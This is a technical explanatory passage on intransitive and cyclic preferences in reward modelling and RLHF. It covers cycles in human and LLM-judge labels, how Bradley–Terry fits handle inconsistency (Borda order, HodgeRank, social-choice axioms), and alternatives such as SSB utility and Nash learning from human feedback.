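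So people disagree about more than small details, as the Condorcet paradox requires. But different rankings need not produce a cycle. If 59% of people always followed the first component's ranking, the majority preferences would match that ranking, without a cycle. The actual components allow for random variation in each choice, so the majority could still reverse that ranking on close pairs, and we can't tell from the component weights alone whether the majorities form a cycle.

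Regenwetter and colleagues' reanalysis of pooled laboratory data does not settle the question either, because data can satisfy the triangle inequality and still have cyclic majorities, as the dissertation adviser's choices did.

### Cycles in the choices of AI judges

Developers also use language models to label comparisons in place of people. A model can judge every pair cheaply, which makes cycles much easier to measure. For comparison, a judge that answered at random would, on average, produce a cycle in 25% of triples (sets of three responses). The formula that Pokharel and colleagues use also implies that no judge can produce cycles in much more than a quarter of the triples when the set of responses is large.

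In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges. For each instruction in the AlpacaEval benchmark, the judge compared the outputs of three language models in pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each output. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

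Their main measure counts both cycles and ties that conflict with another preference. Of the 27 possible patterns of preference among three options, it counts the fourteen that rule out a utility function, except for what appear to be misprints in two cases. They also repeated the analysis without treating close results as ties, so that only cycles counted. The ranges below cover four sets of three models.

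| Judge | Cycles and conflicting ties | Cycles only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | 0.25–2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | 0.25–2.0% |

Most of the failures therefore involve ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much worse on the first measure because its choices depended heavily on which output came first. For more than 96% of instructions, reversing the order changed its choice in at least one of the three comparisons. Averaging the results from the two orders often gave a value close to 50%.

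Its low rate of cycles does not make it a good judge. Xu and colleagues suggest that once averaging had reduced the effect of order, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer outputs, decided the result. A judge that always chose the longer output would never produce a cycle, because outputs can be ranked by length.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were most common when the three models were of similar quality. There were 23 cycles in that set. Only one came from the 217 instructions on which reversing the order of the answers never changed the judge's choice. The other 22 involved at least one choice that depended on order. When the researchers had the judge write out its reasoning first, its choices depended less on order, but the number of cycles rose to 47.

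Averaging over many instructions can remove all cycles. Xu and colleagues found none in the overall results of 20 models when they averaged judgements over both orders of each pair. When they used only one judgement per pair, in a random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Other studies report higher rates. Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. They treat a set of three answers as untestable when one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third cannot then complete a cycle. They probably left such sets out of the total, in which case these rates somewhat overstate the share of cycles among all sets of three, and choosing by coin toss would give a rate above 25%.

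A simple statistical model predicted human preferences about as well as the three judges did, agreeing with the human label 68% of the time compared with their 68–69%. The model cannot produce cycles because it compares weighted totals of nine quality scores, such as coherence and completeness.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of Llama 3 as judges on the UltraFeedback dataset. They counted cases in which the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. The rate was 10.8% for the smaller version and 7.6% for the larger one.

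They also found a likely source of such conflicts. In another experiment, they gave four judges pairs of responses that followed the instructions equally well and allowed ties. The judges declared a tie for only 2–7% of pairs. When the same judges scored each response separately, the scores were equal for 85–93% of pairs. If a judge chooses arbitrarily between equally good responses, some of those choices will form cycles. Separate scores rule out cycles because each response has a number, but they may miss small differences that a direct comparison would reveal.

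A low rate of cycles is only one kind of consistency. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge that draws a new random ranking each time it judges a set. Its answers never form a cycle within one run but are useless as labels. The team tested three models on ranking people for homelessness services and emergency care. Llama had the fewest cycles, while Qwen gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next.

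### Do language models' choices fit one ranking?

A language model's preference labels would be easier for a reward model to represent if they followed a consistent ranking. Whether they do seems to depend on the task and on how researchers combine the language model's answers.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) had ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between gambles, including those that Tversky designed to produce cycles in people. It tested each of 300 combinations of model, gambles and wording against both weak stochastic transitivity and the random-preference model. Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence of a violation, ten of them for the random-preference model. All 11 came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

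This is weaker evidence of consistent preferences than it seems. The researchers combined the answers from both orders of each pair, so a model that always chose whichever gamble was listed first would appear to choose each gamble in every pair half the time. These probabilities satisfy both conditions, even though the model has no preference between the gambles.

Chawla and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models repeatedly compared jokes, pedestrians in the Moral Machine, the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms. Their choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more than random variation around a single ranking could explain, even when the researchers held the prompt and the order fixed. Such a violation need not be a cycle, but the researchers also found cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B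 chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices on new pairs better than a single ranking did. The authors interpret the components of the mixture as different systems of values on moral questions, but on factual questions the components look more like persistent mistakes. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 14B compared US cities by population, two components placed Denver third and the largest component placed it forty-first. Denver is the nineteenth-largest US city.

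Wasson and colleagues found less support for mixtures. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven moral principles. Each model produced 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. The researchers read the probability of each choice from the model's first word of output, before any written reasoning.

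- In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking.
- In 8 of the 60, at least nine tenths of the probability on every pair followed that ranking.
- In 13 of the 60, the probabilities fitted a mixture of rankings.

Random choices on all 21 pairs would fit a single ranking only about once in 400 attempts, so the models' choices had a good deal of structure. But in 26 of 30 cases, reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to fit one.

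The two studies apply different standards to mixtures. Chawla and colleagues ask whether a mixture predicts better than one ranking. A mixture can do so and still get some choice probabilities wrong. Wasson and colleagues require all the probabilities in a set to satisfy the inequalities that a mixture implies.

Pooling also made the preferences more consistent, the opposite of its effect in the Condorcet paradox. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four averaged rankings put physical harm first, as most people did in an earlier study. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any of the 12 separate sets. A reward model trained on such averages could fit them perfectly and still represent a ranking that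 the judge did not follow in any single set.

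## What a fitted reward model does with preferences it cannot represent

When labels contain a cycle, no reward model's scores can match all of them. Training still gives every response a score, choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

### Scores that reproduce each option's wins

Developers fit the Bradley–Terry model by minimising a loss. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. Suppose labelers compared x with y n(x, y) times and chose x w(x, y) times, and let q(x, y) be the model's probability that x wins. If we raise r(x) slightly, the log-probability of each win over y rises at the rate 1 − q(x, y), and the log-probability of each loss falls at the rate q(x, y). The net effect is w(x, y) − n(x, y)q(x, y). At the best scores, small changes no longer help, so these effects add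 up to zero over all the options y that labelers compared with x:

Σ w(x, y) = Σ n(x, y) q(x, y).

The left side is the number of comparisons x won, and the right side is the number the model predicts x would win. The fit therefore matches each option's total wins, even if it gets every individual pair wrong. This assumes the model can give each option any score. A neural network has less freedom, because changing the score of one text also changes the scores of similar texts.

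Suppose labelers compared every pair equally often. If r(x) > r(y), the model gives x a better chance than y of beating any third option, and a better than even chance of beating y. So x has more expected wins than y, and therefore more actual wins. Options with equal scores have the same number of wins. The scores therefore rank the options by average win rate.

Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda order. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan and colleagues, identified the link with preference learning. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the result for equal numbers of comparisons and warns that it may fail otherwise.

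### A cycle looks like coin-tossing

In the Condorcet paradox, two thirds of labelers prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three average a 50% win rate. The fitted reward model gives them equal scores and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

The average loss is then ln 2, or 0.693 per comparison. A model that could predict two thirds for each pair would have a loss of 0.637. A developer who sees only the 0.693 cannot tell this regular pattern from labelers tossing coins, which would produce the same scores and loss. Policy training with the usual penalty would leave the relative probabilities of the three answers unchanged, because their rewards are equal.

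### Missing a utility function that exists

The fit can also go wrong when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose that of 100 labelers, 51 rank three answers a, b, c from best to worst, 48 rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. The majority prefers a to b, a to c, and b to c, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c represent these preferences.

The Bradley–Terry fit does not produce such scores. On average, a wins 1.02 of its two comparisons, b wins 1.48 and c wins 0.50. The fitted scores are about 0.69 for b, 0 for a and −0.78 for c.

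| Comparison | Labelers' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 51% | 33% |
| a over c | 51% | 69% |
| b over c | 99% | 81% |

More training would not correct the order, because the fitted scores have an average loss of 0.580, and any scores that put a level with or above b have a loss of at least 0.606. So the existence of a utility function does not ensure that the Bradley–Terry fit will recover it. Besides a consistent order, the model assumes a relationship between the win rates. If a beats b more than half the time, and b beats c 99% of the time, then a must beat c more than 99% of the time.

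A developer might not want a on top, because almost half of the labelers rank it last and none rank b last. Choosing a follows the majority on each pair, while choosing b gives the highest average win rate. Fitting a reward model determines which answer ranks first without anyone having decided between these criteria.

### Contradictory labels on one pair

If one label records x ≻ y and another records y ≻ x, the labels violate asymmetry. This is the easiest violation for the Bradley–Terry model to accommodate. If labelers compare x only with y, and choose x 70 times and y 30 times, the gap between the fitted scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85.

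The model has finite best-fitting scores only if some labels contradict others. If all 100 labels favoured x, widening the gap between the two scores would always improve the fit. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes how to find data with this problem. It occurs, for example, when the options divide into two groups and members of the first win every comparison with the second. Perfectly consistent labels, which are ideal for representing an order, therefore leave the sizes of the differences undetermined.

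The gap also doesn't show why the labels disagree. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, students differ in whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, US government grants for students from low-income families. Low-income students are a minority but care a lot about the information. Preference learning gives them too little weight, because a strong preference counts for no more than a weak one in a single comparison. Averaging everyone's utilities would give more weight to the students who care most.

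### Differences that labelers cannot notice

Suppose labelers always choose $955 over $950, but have no preference between either sum and $1,080 and choose evenly. The average win rates are then 75% for $955, 50% for $1,080 and 25% for $950. The fitted reward model scores $1,080 halfway between the other two. It predicts that $955 beats $1,080 68% of the time, and that $1,080 beats $950 equally often. The model therefore turns both ties into moderate preferences, and it predicts that labelers will choose $955 over $950 only 82% of the time.

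In the coffee example, the same effect is helpful. Suppose four cups are arranged in order of sweetness, and people choose evenly between neighbours but always choose the less sweet cup in any other pair. The fitted scores rank all four cups correctly by sugar, including neighbours whose order no one could taste directly. The model still wrongly predicts that people will choose the less sweet of two neighbours 67%, 79% and 67% of the time for the three neighbouring pairs, instead of 50%.

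If labelers don't choose evenly, the scores reflect the pattern in their choices. If they settle close calls by picking the longer answer, for example, the reward model will favour length.

### The choice of which pairs to compare

Equal numbers of comparisons are rare in practice. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the fit minimises the average divergence between actual and predicted choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The weights can determine which option ranks first if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. If the model is correct, they make no difference in the long run, because the fit can match the choice probabilities for every pair that labelers compare.

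In the example with 100 labelers, a overtakes b if the developer collects more than 24 times as many comparisons of a with b as of each other pair. Leaving out one pair has a bigger effect.

| Pairs compared | Order of scores | Prediction for the missing pair | Labelers' actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b and b–c | a, b, c | a over c, 99% | 51% |
| a–b and a–c | a, then b and c level | b over c, 50% | 99% |
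| a–c and b–c | b, a, c | b over a, 99% | 49% |

In all three cases, the model fits the pairs it was trained on perfectly, so nothing in the training data reveals the error.

Comparing some pairs more often than others can also break the tie in the Condorcet paradox. If labelers compare a with b twice as often as the other pairs, the scores rank a first, c second and b third. This order agrees with only one of the three majorities, although the order a, b, c would agree with two.

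The Bradley–Terry fit still has an advantage over raw win rates when labelers skip some pairs, because it allows for the low win rate an option may have after facing only strong opponents. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that when pairs are missing, the Borda ranking can differ from the model's ranking even if the model is correct.

Developers can make the data in a way that guarantees the model is correct. Pukdee and colleagues show that it holds exactly when the winning and losing responses come independently from two sources, such as a "good" generator and a "bad" one. The odds of x beating y are then the odds that x came from the good source, divided by the same odds for y, so odds multiply as the model requires. But the score then measures how likely a text is to have come from the good source, so it reflects people's preferences only if they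 prefer that source's texts.

### Separating scores from cycles

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method, now known as HodgeRank, to measure how much of a set of comparisons can be explained by scores. We can define the lead of x over y as the percentage of labelers who choose x minus the percentage who choose y. HodgeRank uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to these leads.

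Suppose a beats b 75% of the time, b beats c 60% of the time, and c beats a 60% of the time, so the winners lead by 50, 20 and 20 percentage points. Score differences add up to zero around a loop, since (s(a) − s(b)) + (s(b) − s(c)) + (s(c) − s(a)) = 0. The leads add up to 90, so no scores can match all three, and least squares spreads the 90-point error equally over the pairs, 30 points each.

| Comparison | Lead | Part explained by scores | Cyclic remainder |
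|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| b over c | 20 | −10 | 30 |
| c over a | 20 | −10 | 30 |

The scores are 10 for a, 0 for c and −10 for b. When labelers compare all pairs equally often, HodgeRank gives the Borda order, as the Bradley–Terry fit does. Unlike that fit, HodgeRank also reports the remainder, the part of the leads that the scores do not explain. The squares of the leads add up to 3,300, and the squares of the parts explained by the scores add up to 600. The scores explain only 18% of the total, so a developer should not trust the ranking. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability".

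Preferences can have a cyclic remainder even when the majorities don't form a cycle. In the example with 100 labelers, a leads b by 2, b leads c by 98, and a leads c by 2. The majorities are consistent, but a third of the total is cyclic because a's lead over c should be the sum of the other two leads, which is 100. Jiang and colleagues distinguish this numerical inconsistency from intransitivity, which concerns only the direction of each preference.

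We can also measure the leads in log odds, and the remainder is then zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses this version to define scores when the model is wrong. For the 100 labelers, this version scores b above a by 1.49 instead of 0.69, because near-unanimous choices have very large log odds and so affect the scores more.

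The remainder has two parts, one from inconsistent triples and the other from longer loops that contain no fully compared triple. If labelers have compared every pair, only inconsistent triples matter. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The inconsistencies are then local, and the scores are reliable for comparing the two groups but not for ranking foods within them.

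An alternative is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels, which voting theorists call the Kemeny ranking. For the leads of 50, 20 and 20, two rankings tie for best: a, b, c and c, a, b. Each agrees with two of the three majorities, whereas the HodgeRank order a, c, b agrees with one. But finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for large sets, while HodgeRank needs only a least-squares calculation.

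For typical reward-model data, a small remainder is weak evidence that scores can represent the preferences. If each response appears in only one comparison, the comparisons form no loops, so scores can fit every comparison. A small remainder is informative only when labelers have compared enough overlapping pairs for inconsistencies to appear. With such data, a model can keep the cyclic part instead of discarding it, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) does by adding a cyclic component to the Bradley–Terry scores.

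### The social-choice criticism

If labelers disagree about what is good, fitting a reward model amounts to holding an election among responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the usual procedure "implicit voting". We can therefore judge it by the standards theorists apply to voting rules.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test two such standards:

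- Pareto optimality: if every voter ranks x above y, so does the result.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce it, the result is that ranking.

When scores can take any values and every pair gets equally many votes, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options in Borda order, so it satisfies Pareto optimality. But it violates majority consistency, as the example of the 100 labelers shows.

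Ge and colleagues prove that fitting with the logistic loss violates both standards when the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features of each response. Their theorem also covers a wide range of other convex losses, and it holds even when every pair gets equally many votes.

A fitted reward model can reverse a unanimous preference. In the construction, three responses with very different features largely determine the weights. Each has a near-copy, and every voter prefers one of these copies, c′, to the original, c. But the weights that best fit the large differences give c a slightly higher reward than c′. Changing the weights enough to reverse this would hardly reduce the loss on c and c′, because their rewards are almost equal, and would increase the loss on the other pairs.

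Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice restores majority consistency. However, Ge and colleagues prove that no rule for linear rewards can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority choices. Their rule therefore considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it chooses a ranking by filling positions from the top, favouring responses that win the most majority contests.

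The theorem about linear rewards applies most directly to a network whose features stay fixed while developers train the final layer. Developers usually train the whole network, which can learn new features to separate c from c′. That might remove the violation of Pareto optimality, but not the violation of majority consistency, which occurs even when scores are unconstrained.

### A reply based on single labels

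Reward models work well in practice even though they fail these standards. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that this is because developers usually pay only one labeler to judge each pair. Every observed proportion is then 0 or 1, and a response's average win rate depends only on how many others it beats. If one response beats all the others, it has the most wins, so the fitted model ranks it first. If the labels form a complete ranking of n responses, the numbers of wins are n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0, and the fitted model reproduces the ranking.

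The proof is correct, but it concerns the recorded labels, not the population's majority. Suppose a developer draws three of our 100 labelers at random, with replacement, and has each judge a different pair. The majority's favourite, a, wins both its comparisons with probability 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%. b wins both of its comparisons with probability 49%, and the labels form a cycle with probability 25%. A reward model also pools labels from many similar prompts. If the same disagreement recurs across them, the proportions are effectively 51% and 99% again, and b gets the highest reward.

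Single labels also don't guarantee Pareto optimality. If the only labels are a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a, all three responses get equal scores, even though every recorded comparison of a with b favours a.

Xiao and colleagues describe the consistency of current practice as "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on labels. They propose that developers who collect several labels per pair train only on the majority's choice. If each labeler ranks all the responses and the scores are unrestricted, the resulting fit satisfies both of Ge and colleagues' standards. This fit would rank the three answers in the order a, b, c.

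This repair makes a 51% majority count as much as a 99% one. When the majorities form a ranking, the training labels contain no contradictions, so again no finite scores fit best. The scores put the options in the right order, but the sizes of the differences between them, which policy training uses, no longer reflect how people chose.

Xiao and colleagues also question whether a ranking is the right goal for a system that generates responses at random. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, they suggest, the system could give that answer 60% of the time. With more than two answers, probabilities can match every pair in this way if and only if the Bradley–Terry model fits. They can't in the Condorcet paradox, because a would have to be twice as probable as b, b twice as probable as c, and c twice as probable as a.

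### Cleaning inconsistent labels

Many developers treat inconsistency as a problem with the data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) accept that human preferences are often intransitive, but they use the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation and try to find and correct inconsistent labels before these dominate training. They collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million to train eight Bradley–Terry reward models.

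Human annotators first verified a smaller set of "gold" labels. Language models then labeled more pairs, using similar gold examples as a guide, and the team focused on pairs like those its current reward model got wrong. For the remaining millions of pairs, the team trained a separate reward model on the gold labels. The team kept a label if that model and either another reward model or the language-model judges agreed with it.

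To test the labeling methods, the team relabeled the gold pairs and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

In a further check against new human judgements, people agreed with 86% of the labels the automatic filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

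The benchmark results are good evidence that many of the original labels were mistakes. A reward model trained on the cleaned data averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. On a benchmark of ordinary users' votes, accuracy was 64.2% for the earlier model, 77.3% with the cleaned data, and 79.8% with the reversed pairs added. About three quarters of the pairs concern objective matters, such as whether code works, where a contradictory label is usually an error.

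However, the agreement figures do not show that the cycles were errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues do not report how many cycles the data contained before or after cleaning. Even a count after cleaning would prove little. Labels that all agree with one reward model cannot form a cycle, so the filter would remove genuine cycles as reliably as mistaken ones.

The gold labels are not neutral either. Annotators followed written guidelines for each pair instead of giving their own preferences, and discarded pairs they could not decide. The paper acknowledges that this may miss minority preferences. On subjective pairs, people working without language-model tools disagreed with the gold labels 24% of the time. Some of those disagreements are probably mistakes and others real differences in taste, but the 24% figure does not separate the two.

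Jiang and colleagues warn that cyclic inconsistencies may be a real feature of the data. To check, a developer could ask several people to judge every pair in a suspected cycle twice. Careless errors should mostly disappear the second time, but a cycle caused by stable disagreement between groups should reappear, with each person giving much the same ranking as before.

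## Learning from preferences without a utility function

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't reproduce a cycle. Some newer methods learn the comparisons directly instead. A function of two options can represent any set of pairwise answers, including cycles. Deciding what to choose is harder, because every option in a cycle loses to some other option.

### Replacing a difference with a function of two options

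When a utility function represents someone's preferences, x ≻ y exactly when u(x) − u(y) is positive. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, develops a theory in which one function of both options, φ(x, y), takes the place of this difference. The person prefers x to y exactly when φ(x, y) > 0, and φ must be skew-symmetric:

φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x).

One motive for the theory was evidence that people's considered judgements break the usual axioms in predictable ways. In a preference reversal, for example, someone chooses a safe bet over a risky one but sets a selling price of $4 for the safe bet and $5 for the risky one. If the prices are sincere, the person is indifferent between the safe bet and $4, and between the risky bet and $5. Assuming they prefer more money to less, no utility function can fit both the prices and the choice.

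For single options, φ exists whenever strict preference is asymmetric. We can set φ(x, y) to 1 if x ≻ y, to −1 if y ≻ x, and to 0 if neither is preferred. This works for sets of any size, without negative transitivity or an order-dense subset, but it only restates the preferences. It also needs a value for every pair of options, whereas a utility function needs only one per option.

The theory says more when people choose between lotteries. If p and q are lotteries with finitely many prizes, then

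φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of prizes. This is the average of φ when we draw one prize from each lottery independently. It is linear in each lottery separately, so the theory has the name skew-symmetric bilinear, or SSB, utility. Germain Kreweras described the form in 1961, and *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* credits Fishburn with the representation theorem, published in 1982.

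*SSB utility theory* (1984) describes a theory that keeps the continuity, convexity and monotonicity of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory but drops transitivity and independence. Preferences determine φ up to multiplication by a positive constant, so the ratios between its values are meaningful. If φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), then φ(p, q) is the difference between the expected utilities of lotteries p and q, so expected utility is a special case.

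An example with a cycle shows why we must drop independence. Suppose labelers choose answer a over b 60% of the time, b over c 70% of the time, and c over a 80% of the time, and let φ(x, y) be x's lead over y in percentage points. Then φ(a, b) = 20, φ(b, c) = 40 and φ(c, a) = 60. The labelers prefer a to b, but if we mix each evenly with c, the mixture containing b beats the mixture containing a 60% of the time.

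These three percentages add up to 210%. If every labeler ranked the options consistently, the total could be at most 200%. So if each labeler gives a fixed answer to each question, at least a tenth of them must have cyclic preferences themselves.

### A best lottery despite the cycle

Whichever of the three answers we pick, most labelers prefer another one. If we can also pick a lottery over the answers, there is always a choice that no other choice beats.

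To prove this, suppose two players each pick a lottery, p and q, and the second player pays the first φ(p, q). John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that, with finitely many options, the largest payment the first player can guarantee equals the smallest upper limit the second player can guarantee. Because φ is skew-symmetric, the players are in identical positions, so this amount is zero. The first player therefore has a lottery p\* with φ(p\*, q) ≥ 0 for every q, which means no lottery is preferred to p\*, even though the preferences over single options form a cycle.

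If both players use p\*, neither can gain by changing lottery alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. To find p\* in our example, we need probabilities at which no answer has an advantage over the mixture. For a, this requires 20p(b) = 60p(c), and for b it requires 40p(c) = 20p(a). So b must be three times as likely as c, and a must be twice as likely as c. The probabilities are therefore 1/3 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c.

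| Answer | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Wins against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| b | 40% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| c | 80% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

In any cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the lead between the other two. Answer c has the largest lead over another answer but the smallest probability, because it usually loses to b, the most common answer in the mixture.

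If labelers compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry model instead gives equal scores to b and c, which each win 55% of their comparisons, and a lower score to a, which wins 40%. If the answers start out equally likely, the trained policy then gives b and c equal probabilities whatever the penalty. With almost no penalty, it chooses b and c half the time each, and a policy that always answers b beats it 60% of the time.

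When φ measures majority leads, voting theorists call p\* a maximal lottery. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses the name minimax winner, and lists Kreweras and Fishburn among its originators. The paper also mentions that if two populations have the same minimax winner, it remains one after they merge. This consistency property would be useful to a developer who combines two preference datasets.

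### Nash learning from human feedback

A policy is a lottery over responses, so the same idea applies to language models. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposes three steps.

1. Developers train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses, x and y, and predicts P(x, y), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers x. They can start with a language model that they ask to pick the better answer, and then train it on human labels.
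2. They extend the predictions to policies. P(π, π′) is the probability that a response from policy π beats one from policy π′, averaged over prompts.
3. They look for the policy with the best worst case, which is the solution to max over π of min over π′ of P(π, π′).

A policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, so its worst-case win rate is at most 50%. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so by the minimax theorem some policy has a worst-case win rate of exactly 50%.

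The first step also makes the result less dependent on which pairs labelers compare. Given enough data, the best prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer x, whatever other pairs are in the dataset. If the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions are wrong, its ranking can change when the mix of pairs changes. Munos and colleagues add that real preference models still depend somewhat on the data, since they are less accurate where comparisons are scarce.

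The third step is difficult because training can cycle. Suppose the policy competes against its current self, and training raises the probability of whatever wins. If it mostly answers b, then a wins most often and becomes more common. Then c wins most often, and after that b again. With standard methods, the average of the policies over the course of training approaches the equilibrium, but computing that average would mean storing many copies of a language model.

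Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, instead trains against a blend of the current policy π and the starting policy μ. The blend gives each response y a probability proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ), where η is the step size and τ is the strength of a penalty. Each update multiplies the blend's probability for y by e^(ηw), where w is how often y beats a response drawn from the blend, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

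This method solves a version of the game in which each player's penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its policy from μ. The game has exactly one equilibrium, and with suitable step sizes the current policy itself approaches it. After T updates, the divergence of the policy from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The guarantee is weaker when τ is small, and it applies to policies that store every probability in a table, not to neural networks.

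The penalty also changes the equilibrium. In our example, if a, b and c start out equally likely and τ is 0.1, their probabilities are 24%, 48% and 28% instead of 33%, 50% and 17%.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than a reward does. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size each care about a different pair of answers, and their combined preferences form a cycle. If one group goes from slightly smaller than the others to slightly larger, maximising the reward switches from always producing one answer to always producing another, while the equilibrium probabilities barely change. The contrast is weaker with the usual penalty, because nearly equal rewards then also leave the probabilities nearly unchanged, so reward training would not switch so abruptly.

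### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat a model trained with an ordinary reward in 59.8% of comparisons. That version trained against a mix of its current and starting policies, weighted heavily toward the current one. A version trained only against its current policy won 48.9% of comparisons with the reward-trained model, and one trained only against the starting policy won 14.8%.

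The result does not show that modelling cycles helps, because the two methods used different learned models, whose quality also affects the outcome. The researchers say they did not set out to show that one method is superior. The versions of Nash learning all used the same kind of preference model, so the large differences among them came from the choice of opponent.

The judge's comparisons contain a cycle among three of the 14 models. A policy formed by averaging earlier ones beat the reward-trained model 51.0% of the time, the reward-trained model beat the self-play model 51.1% of the time, and the self-play model beat the averaged policy 51.2% of the time. Chance might explain such small margins. The best version of Nash-MD beat all 13 other models, so the equilibrium of a game played with these 14 models would be to always use that one.

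### A single policy that competes with itself

Swamy and colleagues simplify training by using only one policy. Their method, self-play preference optimization, samples several outputs from the policy, compares them with each other, and uses each output's win rate as its reward. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the policy to increase that reward.

Because the game is symmetric, two players that start with the same policy and learn by the same rule face the same problem at every step and so remain identical. Simulating one of them is therefore enough, and the average of its policies over time approaches the minimax winner.

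Unlike the reward from a fixed reward model, the reward for an answer in this method changes as the policy changes. In our example, if the policy starts by choosing a, b and c equally often, b and c each win 53% of the time and a wins 43%, so training first reduces how often the policy chooses a. This removes most of the answers that c can beat, so the reward for c falls.

In a test with three options and three groups of people, Swamy and colleagues found that self-play reached the minimax winner almost exactly, whereas training with a reward model always ended with a single option. The comparison was demanding because they updated the reward model continuously during training. They also designed a cyclic preference over the direction in which a simulated four-legged robot travels. The policy learned to sweep around a circle, as the preference's symmetry suggests it should.

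In other tests, a single underlying reward determined the preferences, so there were no cycles. Self-play still often learned from fewer samples than the reward-model approach. That advantage must come from something other than handling cycles, such as not having to learn a reward model first. When the researchers reversed some of the labels at random, self-play did about as well in some environments and noticeably worse in others. They attribute this to the reward model's ability to average out errors.

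All these tests used small choice problems or simulated robots, not language models. With a language model, the method needs at least two responses to each prompt to compare.

### When the equilibrium is a single response

Nash learning can produce the same answer every time. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair of responses splits labelers evenly, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when a majority prefers that response to each of the others. That response is then the only equilibrium.

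Suppose a majority prefers y to every other response. A policy that always answers y wins at least half the time against any opponent, and more than half if the opponent ever answers differently, so it is the only equilibrium. Conversely, if always answering y is an equilibrium, no other response beats y by a majority, and since there are no ties, y beats every other response.

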